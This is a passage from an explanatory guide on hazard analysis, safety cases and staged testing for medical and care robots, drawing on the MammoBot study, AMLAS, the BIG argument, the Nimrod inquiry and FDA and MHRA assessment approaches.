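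| Given too early or too late | The robot lifts before the patient has leaned forward |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The motor stops while the patient is half-standing, or pulls her off balance after she is upright |

The last row applies to actions that continue over time, according to *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024). By that reasoning, pressing the stop button halfway through a lift could itself cause a fall.

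To explain why a robot might give an unsafe command, the team looks at the information the command is based on. A controller (a person or a program) acts on an internal model of the current situation, and that model can be wrong even if the sensors work. The example robot might lift too early because its software classifies a patient as leaning forward to stand when she is reaching for her slippers.

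Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They helped create the method, and their handbook refers readers to STPA workshop presentations for the details, so the claim needs independent support. The case for using STPA on robots doesn't depend on this claim, because a list of broken parts would leave out a lift that happens at the wrong moment while every part is working.

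### The MammoBot study

In April 2026, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues published *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, a hazard analysis of MammoBot, a prototype robot at the University of York. Its two arms support patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients in position because of the radiation. Thermal cameras track the patient's posture, and sensors in the robot's wrists measure force. Rules for industrial robots are often meant to limit contact with people, but MammoBot has to hold someone in a position that may be uncomfortable.

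The researchers began with a process model, a diagram of the whole examination. Radiographers and radiologists contributed clinical knowledge, and roboticists explained what the arms could safely do. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a UK charity, described the difficulties patients might have. The diagram has eight main stages, from start-up through posture detection, movement planning and arm positioning to the X-ray and the patient's release. Checks between stages must succeed before the robot continues. The researchers used this model to write 19 requirements for the system.

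The team then applied SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which uses five guide words to prompt people to think of deviations. At each step in the diagram, they asked what would happen if the robot did not act (omission), acted without a valid trigger (commission), acted early, acted late or used a wrong value. They recorded causes, effects, safeguards and design changes, and rated each deviation from "high" down to "annoyance". Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts took part. The paper does not list the patient representatives among the participants. This seems a missed opportunity, since they might have known of reactions that the others would not expect.

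The MammoBot team used STPA only for the actions of radiographers and patients, and SHARD for technical faults. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* had earlier used STPA similarly for user errors. The MammoBot team found 35 unsafe actions and rated 19 of them "high". For example, a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient has settled, or approve a movement without reviewing the safety margins. A patient might move unexpectedly or be unable to report pain. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, including trusting the automation too much.

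Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards come from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than from broken components. This is plausible, but their methods made that result more likely. Two of the five guide words concern timing, and the STPA covered only what people do. The SHARD table also lists many ordinary faults, such as failed sensors and calibration errors.

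Based on the analysis, the researchers tightened all 19 requirements and added eight. The robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command within a second. Under the revised requirement, it must first confirm that start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready. A new requirement prevents any single user action from starting a movement, an X-ray or the patient's release. These changes make safety depend less on a person's timing.

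### One hazard from start to finish

In the process model, the radiographer triggers the X-ray once the patient and the robot's arms are still. The team applied the guide word "early" and considered an X-ray taken before that point. The image could be poor, so the patient might need a second exposure and receive more radiation. Possible causes included a wrong readiness signal and a failed interlock (a device that blocks an action until certain conditions hold). Using STPA, the team also considered that a rushed radiographer might trigger the X-ray without checking that the patient is stable. The team rated the hazard "high" in both analyses.

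The original requirement was for the robot to maintain the patient's posture and notify the radiographer of any deviation. A notification helps only if the radiographer notices it in time. The revised requirements lock the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are motionless, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms, all at the same time. If the lock works, pressing the trigger too early does nothing. The revised requirements also include a minimum wait after any change of posture.

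Under ISO 14971, the lock is a protective measure, and some risk remains. If the cameras wrongly show that the patient is still, the lock can open too soon. The wait could also create a new risk, because a patient held in a strenuous position gets tired and may move. The SHARD table lists fatigue as a possible effect of a late X-ray. Stefanakos and colleagues do not specify how long the wait should be. Until someone chooses and tests a duration, nobody can know whether the wait removes more risk than it adds.

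### Hazards from learned software

Learned software can be wrong without giving any sign. The MammoBot team rated failing to detect the patient's posture as an "annoyance", since the radiographer can adjust the posture manually, but rated detecting the wrong posture as "high". In the second case, the robot may continue as normal.

Some of MammoBot's safeguards depend on the software's estimate of its own confidence. One blocks adjustments to the arms when confidence in the posture is low. But a learned model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, especially when an image differs from its training data. Requiring the same answer in several successive images would filter out brief errors but not persistent ones. Another type of sensor offers a better check, and the team recommends combining infrared and depth sensing with the radiographer's confirmation. That confirmation may be a weak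 check, because people can rely too much on software. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* also considers this problem in its STPA of diagnostic AI.

Unfamiliar patients and rooms can also cause errors. If the example robot's software learned from patients in hospital gowns on a bright ward, it might misjudge the position of a leg in a plaster cast or under a blanket at night. A team can look for these situations by checking what the training data left out for each part of the intended use, such as the patients, their clothing, nearby equipment and the lighting.

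The software may also work worse for some groups, and an average can hide this. Suppose patients with a tremor account for 10% of the example robot's stands and have 5.5 harmful falls per 10,000 stands, while everyone else has 0.5. The overall rate is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1 per 10,000, which matches the manufacturer's claim. Yet patients with a tremor would suffer more than half of the falls, at almost three times the average rate for lifting by hand. Their own rate by hand might also be above average, so the team would need to measure it. The manufacturer could exclude these patients from the intended use, but excluding them can also do harm. MammoBot exists because ordinary breast screening excludes people who cannot hold the required positions.

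### What the analysis cannot show

No one can prove that a hazard analysis lists every hazard. SHARD depends on the imagination of the analysts and on whether the finished robot matches the design they studied. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a modelled workflow rather than a working clinic, and that their results are not evidence of assured safety.

A manufacturer can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams search separately. If one finds 30 hazards, the other finds 25 and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 25 ÷ 15 = 50. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 10 may be missing. This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training probably miss some of the same hazards, which would make the estimate too low.

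The list also depends on what the team counts as harm. The MammoBot ratings have only one level for non-physical harm, "annoyance", and the researchers say future work should cover more serious distress. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy technique, includes mental distress to patients or staff as a separate hazard.

STPA and SHARD do not show how likely each event is, either. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains that STPA produces scenarios, whereas a fault tree can include probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail randomly in the way such probabilities require. For instance, if the example robot's software misjudges every leg in a cast, how often it makes this error depends on how many patients with casts the ward admits.

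ISO 14971 still requires an estimate of probability, though it can be qualitative. The MammoBot ratings can't provide one because they describe how serious and immediate the consequences would be. A hospital could not tell from the "high" rating whether to expect an early X-ray once a day or once a decade, and it would take testing to find out.

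## Write and judge the safety case

Once the team has listed the hazards and chosen controls, someone has to decide whether those controls are good enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that people who did not build the robot can check it. Without one, a hospital gets test reports and has to guess which report addresses which safety concern.

### The parts of an argument

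A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the arms stop within 0.2 seconds". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a timing log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge. In this example, the argument has to show why a test with a weighted dummy predicts how the arms would stop when holding a patient. The context sets the conditions in which the claim should hold, and an assumption is something the safety case relies on without proof.

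Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Each claim is a rectangle, with the broadest claim at the top. A parallelogram explains how a claim is split into smaller ones, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Context goes in a rounded box, assumptions in ovals marked A, and justifications in ovals marked J. A hollow diamond under a claim means that its support has not yet been developed. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context. No claim may support itself, either directly or through other claims.

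The arrows in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram matter as much as the boxes. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), drawing two sub-claims beneath a claim asserts that the claim is true if both sub-claims are. That assertion can be wrong even when both sub-claims are right. The working group, part of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineers' organisation, also warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. But a reviewer can point to a particular arrow and dispute it, which is harder to do with 200 pages of prose.

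### A small case for the example robot

The top claim for the example robot might be: "The robot is acceptably safe for helping adult inpatients stand up from bed if they can bear part of their own weight and a trained nurse is within reach, on wards 4 and 5 between 7 am and 9 pm." The claim limits the intended use to the wards and hours the evidence will cover, so using the robot at night would require new evidence and a new claim.

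"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. Suppose the manufacturer and the hospital agree to define it as no more than 2 harmful falls per 10,000 stands, the rate when staff help by hand, with no group of patients doing worse than it would with staff help. The people writing the safety case attach this definition to the top claim as context and then split the claim into five parts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
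|---|---|---|
| Perception: the software hardly ever judges a patient ready when she is not | Results on recorded stands from these wards, broken down by patient group, clothing and lighting | The camera stays where the installer put it |
| Movement: speed and force stay within limits even if the software gives a wrong command | Bench tests of a separate limiter that contains no learned software | Test dummies shift their weight roughly as patients do |
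| Stopping: if a lift stops at any height, the arms hold the patient or lower her gently | Tests that cut the power or press the stop button at many heights | The backup battery has enough charge |
| Users: the nurse checks the patient first and stays within reach | Observed practice sessions with interruptions; training records; rosters | The ward is as well staffed as its roster |
| Maintenance: the robot goes on performing as it did in the tests | Inspection and calibration records; tests after every software change | Staff report a knocked camera |

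British regulators seem to want much the same things. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and civil aviation. Participants expected evidence that included explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, guarantees that operators can intervene, plans for recovering from malfunctions, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. They were discussing inspection robots, which don't handle patients, but their expectations apply well to medical and care robots too.

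A lifting robot's stopping mechanism should be independent of the software that decides when to lift. If the same camera software made both decisions, a single wrong estimate of the patient's posture could make both wrong. The sub-claim on movement therefore relies on a limiter with no learned software.

The sub-claim on users is weaker than it looks because a nurse can notice a caught foot before the lift begins but, given the timing described earlier, can hardly stop a fall once it starts. A reviewer should reject any version of this case in which nurse supervision is the main protection against a fall.

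The five sub-claims also leave a gap, because none of them covers a patient whose condition changes during the lift. All five could be true and a patient could still faint halfway up. The authors could add a sixth sub-claim about detecting a faint. They could also add it with a hollow diamond underneath, so that the hospital at least knows the question is open.

### A flawed version and its repair

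Suppose the manufacturer supports the perception claim with a single result from another hospital, where the software judged the position of patients' feet correctly in 99.9% of 20,000 stands. (These numbers are invented, like all the others for this robot.) This result doesn't support the claim, even though it is accurately reported and the test was large, because the claim is about wards 4 and 5.

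All 20 errors were dangerous ones, in which the software classified both feet as flat when they weren't, and all 20 happened while a blanket hid the patient's feet. Blankets hid the feet in 1,000 of the stands, or 5%, so the error rate with a blanket was 2%. On wards 4 and 5, which are colder, blankets hide the feet in 40% of stands. The same software would make the error there in 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 of stands, or 8 in every 1,000 instead of 1, which is still an accuracy of 99.2%. If one premature lift in 20 injures the patient, as assumed earlier for this hazard, there would be 4 harmful falls per 10,000 stands, double the rate when staff help by hand.

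Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure even with local patients, because it counts every error equally. If the software tells a nurse to wait when the patient is ready, they lose a few seconds, but if it tells the nurse to proceed when the patient isn't ready, the patient could break a hip.

To repair the case, the manufacturer should first rewrite the claim to name the dangerous error and the wards. It should then break down the old results, which already showed the problem, and add recordings from wards 4 and 5. An error rate of 8 in 1,000 is too high, so the robot also has to change, for example by adding the pressure mat suggested earlier. If the mat let through one premature lift in 100, this hazard would cause about 0.04 harmful falls per 10,000 stands.

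That last figure depends on the camera and the mat failing independently, but a bunched-up blanket might both hide a foot from the camera and press on the mat. The assumption of independence should have its own oval in the diagram and its own test. Most of this repair is work on the robot and its evidence, since improving only the wording would not have made any patient safer.

### How AMLAS argues for a learned component

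The perception claim depends on a trained model, so its developers cannot support it by pointing to the line of code that recognises a foot. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for arguing this kind of claim. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for that part of the argument.

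In the scoping stage, the team takes the safety requirements from the hazard analysis and decides how much of each one the model must meet. A mat that blocks premature lifts would reduce the model's share. The team then turns that share into measurable requirements. "Do not lift a patient whose feet are not flat" might become a performance requirement to locate each heel to within two centimetres, plus a robustness requirement to do so when the patient is wearing slippers, when a blanket covers the feet and when the light is dim. AMLAS always requires both kinds. The requirements should also reflect how bad each error is. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than one that misreads it as 70.

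Data gets the most detailed treatment, and for good reason, since the flawed case above went wrong there. The team has to specify four properties:

- **Relevance** is how well the data match the place of use. A British prognosis tool built on data from American hospitals needs an account of how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries.
- **Completeness** is whether the data cover the variations the model will meet. These multiply quickly. For 43 types of road sign in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations.
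- **Accuracy** includes the labels that people put on the data. In one study of eye images, the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.
- **Balance** is whether some groups dominate. DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were men, although doctors would use it for women too.

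During learning, the developers log their choices and test candidate models on data held back from training. Verification uses another set of data, which the developers must not see, because if they know the hard examples, they can fix those examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The people who collect this data should try to make the model fail. For the example robot, they might film patients in plaster casts with a blanket over one leg at dusk.

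The team can also use mathematical proof at this stage, but Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that some proofs mean little in practice. For example, a hospital learns almost nothing about how a system performs in dim light from a proof that its answer stays the same if every pixel changes by less than 0.06.

In the deployment stage, the team installs the model in the real machine, predicts what errors the model will make and shows that the system can tolerate them. The team also has to monitor the assumptions while the robot is in use. For instance, if the tests covered only well-lit rooms, the robot should measure the light and not lift when a room is too dark.

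AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models trained once on labelled examples. It also assumes that the safety requirements are correct, so a team could complete all six stages and show only that the model reliably meets the wrong requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, followed AMLAS, which produces 34 separate items of evidence for one component. A small manufacturer may struggle to produce that much, and a busy reviewer may be swayed by the volume of evidence.

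Still, the method can change a product, as it is meant to. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can harm patients. On past cases, the first version recommended such changes 35% of the time, against 3% for the clinicians who had treated those patients. To reduce this hazard, the researchers, guided by AMLAS, penalised sudden changes during training and adjusted the model's inputs, and the figure fell to 8%. That is still more than double the clinicians' rate, and it measures recommendations on old records rather than injuries to patients.

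### What the BIG argument adds

BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues fit the argument about the model into a larger one, with an ethical argument at the top, an argument about the whole system supporting it, and arguments about particular models below that.

In the system argument, the team has to show that the robot stays safe both inside and outside its defined conditions. Someone will eventually wheel the example robot to a ward with different beds, and the case should explain what happens then. Citing a ban in the manual is a poor answer if the robot could recognise the bed and refuse to lift. The system argument also covers staffing, how much people rely on the software, and backup or monitoring parts that can catch the model's mistakes. According to the paper, monitoring is limited because nobody supplies the right answer for an image during use,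 which makes it hard to tell when an image classifier is wrong.

The team also has to know how people really work. In one of the paper's examples, from intensive care, nurses are supposed to wait for a written prescription before they start an infusion. In an emergency, doctors sometimes ask for the infusion first and write the prescription afterwards. A machine that required the prescription would follow the rules but could delay treatment. The example robot could cause a similar problem if it took two minutes to start when a patient urgently needed the toilet. Some patients would get up by themselves, and if they fell, a safety case that counted only falls during robot-assisted stands would miss it.

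The ethical argument addresses who benefits and who bears the risk. For the example robot, that means checking groups such as the invented patients with a tremor, who suffered more than half of the falls. The BIG argument includes a claim that no group bears risk without any benefit. It also covers harms other than injury. For an assisted-dressing robot that also controls the curtains and heating and can call a support team, the concerns include privacy, dignity and whether the user can withdraw permission.

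The BIG argument has a separate part for general-purpose models, which would matter if the example robot used a foundation model to talk to patients. Developers of such models have begun to write safety cases, and the UK AI Security Institute has researched them since 2024, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts. Those cases mostly deal with catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so the robot's maker has to show for itself that the robot will understand a patient with slurred speech who says "wait". Lee, Zhu and colleagues add that an outside supplier may update its model without the system's owner controlling the change, so the hospital could have a safety case for software it no longer runs.

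The BIG argument is a plan for a safety case, and its examples come from separate projects on dressing, sepsis, drones and wildfires. The paper does not apply every layer of the argument to a single medical robot, and it describes case studies on real systems as urgently needed.

### Safety cases and checklists

A compliance checklist records whether the robot has certain features or has passed certain tests. For example, it may require an emergency stop within the user's reach. The robot could meet that requirement even if pressing the stop dropped the patient. The matching claim in a safety case would be that pressing the stop at any height leaves the patient supported.

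Checklists have advantages, though. They are cheap, two inspectors will usually agree on the answers, and a manufacturer can't pass one by writing persuasively. For well-understood dangers such as electric shock, a standard test is better than a new argument from every manufacturer.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Habli and colleagues explain that the regulator sets the goal and leaves the company to work out how to meet it and show that it has, because the company knows its technology best. Detailed rules can fall behind in a fast-changing industry. Offshore oil and railways later adopted safety cases, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

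The example robot probably needs both a standards checklist and a safety case. Passing the electrical and mechanical standards can be evidence within the case. But there is no standard test for software that decides when a frail patient is ready to stand, so somebody has to argue that it is safe. The drawback of a safety case is that it needs a reader who can judge it. A small care home with no engineer on its staff can complete a checklist but may be unable to spot a step in the argument that the evidence doesn't support, so it would need outside help.

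### Infusion pumps, hospitals and the Nimrod

The FDA's best-known reason for requesting safety cases was a series of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into patients' veins. Between 2005 and 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The causes included software faults and confusing controls. The FDA recommended, in draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014, that manufacturers submit what it calls a safety assurance case, which links claims about a pump to evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with the pump's hazards.

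Pumps are a useful precedent for robots because both combine software and motors and are used by hurried nurses. They are less useful as evidence that safety cases work. The FDA began requesting assurance cases as part of a wider effort to improve pumps, so even a clear drop in injuries would be hard to credit to them.

Mark Sujan, one of the authors of the BIG argument, has led two reviews of how health care might use safety cases. In 2013 he and his colleagues reported that people in health care knew little about them, and that hospitals had too small a part in certifying devices. In 2016 they compared six British industries and concluded that health care might do better to use safety cases to lay out risks than to prove to a regulator that a service is safe enough. They worried that hospitals had less mature safety management than, say, nuclear plants, and might turn the exercise into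 box-ticking. (The NHS in England already requires a form of safety case for health software.)

A poorly prepared safety case can miss a fatal danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the accident, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Preparing it had been the best chance to find decades-old design flaws, but the people involved largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and an independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

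The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss, and quotes its phrase "culture of paper safety". This makes the inquiry sound more hostile to safety cases than it was. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter and easier to read, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. That seems like good advice for hospitals, which have used patient hoists for decades and could easily assume that a robotic one is safe.

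### The confirmation-bias objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard method, is the best-known critic of safety cases, and explained her position in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main psychological objection is that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wrote in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that this leads to incorrect safety cases, and that most of the published ones she had seen were incorrect.

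This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the example robot has its hidden fault, and the manufacturer runs trials of 1,000 stands at each of five hospitals. As worked out earlier, each trial has a 37% chance of no harmful fall, so the chance that at least one of the five trials has no harmful fall is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. The engineers could cite that trial and sincerely blame the falls in the others on poor training or an early version of the software. If they had to report all five, the chance of a record with no harmful falls would be 0.37⁵, or less than 1%.

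Leveson would instead have regulators require a specific process, which she argues is not subject to confirmation bias because nobody selects what to show the regulator. She is right that a fixed list of tests and a duty to report every result would stop the trick with the five trials. But people also make choices within a process, such as which patients to film, which deviations to take seriously and what counts as an error. A team that was sure its robot was safe could complete every step of STPA and still list few ways it could cause harm.

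Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies write a safety case only at the end of development.

One reply is independent review. Another member of the mailing list summarised Leveson's worry as being that the regulator slips into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator don't suffer badly from it. That was a fair question then, but it sounds less convincing since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, after which investigators criticised how far the regulator had relied on Boeing's own staff. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser. Independent review probably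 helps only if the reviewers have enough time, have the raw data, and don't depend on the manufacturer for their next contract.

Another reply is to write the doubts into the case. In the BIG argument, certain points in the diagram link to a separate argument about how much confidence they deserve. For example, the claim that the team has found all the hazards links to an account of how it looked for them and who reviewed the list. This makes weak support easier to see, provided the case's writers are willing to admit it.

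The most promising reply is to ask someone to argue against the safety case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group considers critical evaluation essential for removing bias and particularly recommends doing it as a debate. The 2021 edition of its standard added a way to draw counter-arguments in the same diagram as the claims they dispute. For the example robot, a nurse and an engineer from outside the project could have a week to argue that the robot will drop someone. The hospital should then see their best argument and the manufacturer's answer to it.

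It is still unclear whether safety cases reduce harm. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence, and write that industries adopt them because they look sensible. Their effect is hard to measure because accidents are rare and industries tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, when they are making many other changes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that other safety activities face the same questions about whether they work and are worth the cost. The weak evidence is a reason to be cautious about claiming that safety cases work, but it doesn't show that a checklist would do better.

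A hospital should still ask for a safety case before it uses a robot like this. Writing down the assumptions is little work compared with the harm of a broken hip, and anyone who asked where the 99.9% came from would have found the blanket problem. But the hospital should lower its estimate of the risk only if the tests and the changes to the robot justify it, however well the document is written.

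### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has an afternoon with a safety case could start with these.

- Which patients, wards and hours does the top claim cover, and do they match how staff will really use the robot at 3 am?
- What number does "acceptably safe" stand for, who chose it, and did they choose it before or after seeing the results?
- Could everything beneath an arrow be true and the claim above it still be false? It is worth trying this on the two or three most important arrows.
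- Whose patients produced the evidence, and what is the dangerous error rate in the group that did worst?
- Which trials did the manufacturer run and not cite? Ask for the full list, including any that it abandoned.
- Can one failure, such as a moved camera, defeat both the robot's judgement and the control that should catch its mistakes?
- Which assumption would hurt the most people if it turned out to be wrong, and who on the ward would notice?
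- How many hazards are still open, and whose job is it to close each one?
- Does the case describe the software version that the hospital will actually receive?
- Who argued that the robot was unsafe, and what did the manufacturer change as a result?

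## Test in stages before full use

Developers still have to find out how often the example robot lifts too early and how often a nurse misses it. Testing the robot on patients straight away would give the quickest answer, but mistakes could harm them. Developers therefore usually start with bench tests, simulation, tests on artificial bodies or animals, tests with staff, and shadow mode, in which the software runs on live data without affecting anyone. They then try the robot on a few closely supervised patients and, if all goes well, release it more widely.

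*Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar order for human-shaped robots. A humanoid would have to show basic skills in a laboratory, cope with varied surroundings in simulation and elsewhere, and then work in a realistic operating room with no patient in it. At each step it would have to meet safety thresholds fixed beforehand. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends thresholds that are both clinically meaningful and detectable, and warns that a statistically significant change is not necessarily clinically important.

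### Bench tests and simulated operating rooms

In bench tests, engineers run the machine without a patient. For the example robot, they could lift weighted dummies, cut the power at different heights and send the motor nonsensical commands. At one lift a minute, they would complete 10,000 lifts in a week, enough to find many worn parts and slow brakes. But dummies can't reproduce what patients do, such as grabbing the bed rail or trying to sit down halfway up. If the robot drops even one dummy, the engineers should stop testing until they have found and fixed the cause, since patients will be harder to hold.

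Simulation lets developers vary the surroundings easily. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports on a talk by Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist whose team makes three-dimensional replicas of real operating rooms. The team tries different versions of the software in a replica, then runs one on a physical robot in a mock operating room. Unberath said that a machine following a fixed plan needs evidence of accuracy and repeatability. A machine that chooses its own next move also needs tests across the situations where it must choose.

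In *ActOR*, his group (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described a humanoid robot that clears up after surgery. It uses one camera on the wall and another on its head, and a large language model plans its work. In two simulated rooms, the robot completed 50 of 60 tasks. When the researchers deliberately stopped it a metre or two short of its target, moved the object, or put its first grasp off by 5 to 8 centimetres, it completed 31 of 60. It recovered worst from bad grasps, completing only 5 of those 18 trials.

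In the physical mock room, the robot put a bottle in the biohazard bin in 14 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Five of the six failures involved perception, because the software missed the bottle or mistook it for something else. In 60 simulated trials in which the robot could not see every target at the start, the full system failed 12 times, and only one failure involved perception. The tasks were not identical, but a team relying on the simulation would probably have worked on the wrong problem instead of perception.

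These figures don't measure safety. Success meant that the objects reached the right place within 30 minutes, and the researchers assumed that nobody else was in the room. A robot that often fails to recover from ordinary disturbances in simulation should not move to the next stage of testing. This one succeeded 5 times in 18 after a bad grasp, which would be reason enough to keep it away from anything fragile.

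### Artificial bodies, animals and staff

A phantom is an artificial model of a body part. It can show whether a surgical robot cuts where it should, but most phantoms, unlike live animals, do not bleed or breathe. Unberath also described a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) compared humanoids with established surgical robots and found promise, but also technical problems that developers would have to solve before clinical use. Animal tests do not reproduce human anatomy or the effects of most human diseases. Testing should not move to the next stage if the robot damages tissue it was meant to avoid in an animal, even if the surgeon can repair the damage.

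A robot that helps people out of bed can't be usefully tested on animals. Healthy volunteers in a ceiling harness would be better substitutes for patients, though a volunteer pretending to have a weak leg will still catch herself when she stumbles. If the harness ever has to hold a volunteer's weight, the team should find out why before continuing the tests.

In usability tests, real staff use the robot in a mock ward, preferably with alarms, interruptions and a colleague asking for help. These tests can show that a nurse misreads the screen or turns away during a lift. Hani Marcus, first author of an international framework for surgical robots, told UCLH, his London hospital trust, that such evaluations should cover how surgeons interact with the robots. But people are careful when someone is watching, and an afternoon's test is too short to reveal the drop in attention that the MHRA expects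 as users come to trust a product. If several nurses make the same dangerous mistake, the manufacturer should change the robot rather than rely on more training.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software receives live patient data, but staff do not act on its output. The AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and companies try out ways to regulate medical AI, is a good example. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products, all of them software, from 51 applications.

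One was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Its maker tested two safeguards, first virtually and then in a shadow run. The Shell removes invented content, and the Context Guardrail blocks instructions that would push the software beyond its intended purpose. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the guardrail worked in virtual tests full of deliberate misuse but had little effect in the real world, where users rarely attempted misuse.

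The MHRA describes the Shell as consistently effective in both virtual tests and real use, which slightly overstates the results. In virtual tests, it cut the share of text outside the product's purpose from 2.2% to 0.3%, a reduction of 86%. In real use, the share fell from 2.9% to 1.3%, a reduction of 55%. Out-of-scope text was therefore still more than four times as common in real use as in the virtual tests. The MHRA says the case studies are not its policy. The company did the testing and analysis itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate the gap between its virtual and real results.

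Shadow mode suits recommendations because the right answer often doesn't depend on what the software does. Doctors can compare the software's opinion on whether a scan shows a tumour with the later diagnosis, though they won't learn how they would have reacted to the opinion. A lift, however, has to be judged by what happens to the patient. If the example robot selects a lift in shadow mode, its motor stays off and a nurse helps the patient up, so the test can't show whether the patient would have kept her balance in the robot's arms.

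Shadow mode also cannot test how a robot responds to the results of its own actions, such as a failed grasp, because the robot does not act. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, allowing the robot to retry and replan after a failure raised the number of successful trials from 28 to 50 out of 60.

The manufacturer can still test the example robot's perception this way. The software would record when it classified each patient as ready, and the team would compare that time with readings from a pressure mat and the nurse's judgement. If the software classified patients as ready too early more often than the safety case allows, either overall or in any one group, the motor should stay off.

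### The FDA's competency assessment

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests assessing generative AI devices somewhat like doctors, with examinations followed by supervised practice. The "competency assessment" would begin with benchmarking, or running the device through standard, reusable tests. In the next step, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer would check that the device works with real users and patients, or in conditions that represent them. WSGR, a law firm, stresses that the manufacturer would have to test the finished device as hospitals will use it, and that a good score for the foundation model inside it would not be enough.

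Innolitics lists ten things the benchmarks could measure. Some concern safety, such as whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its purpose and indicates when it is uncertain. Others concern clinical skill, including knowledge, calculation and communication. The tests would also cover repeated runs and different groups of patients. For software that plans and acts by itself, they would check whether it detects errors in its tools and seeks a person's approval before doing something irreversible. Too much caution would also count as a failure, for example if a companion robot sent every resident to the emergency department.

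Clinical confirmation could take five forms, listed roughly from least to most rigorous:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device runs in shadow mode.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. The manufacturer runs a study with new patients, possibly a randomised trial.

Suppose the example robot also used generative AI to understand speech. The benchmark might include hundreds of recordings of people saying "wait", some with slurred speech or strong accents. For clinical confirmation, actors could say it halfway through a lift, while a nurse was talking and the television was on. The benchmark would be easy to repeat after every update, but a device can do well on a familiar test without being good at the job. According to the FDA's summary of a talk by Badano, an FDA scientist, benchmarks allow large comparisons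 but risk fitting a system to one set of data.

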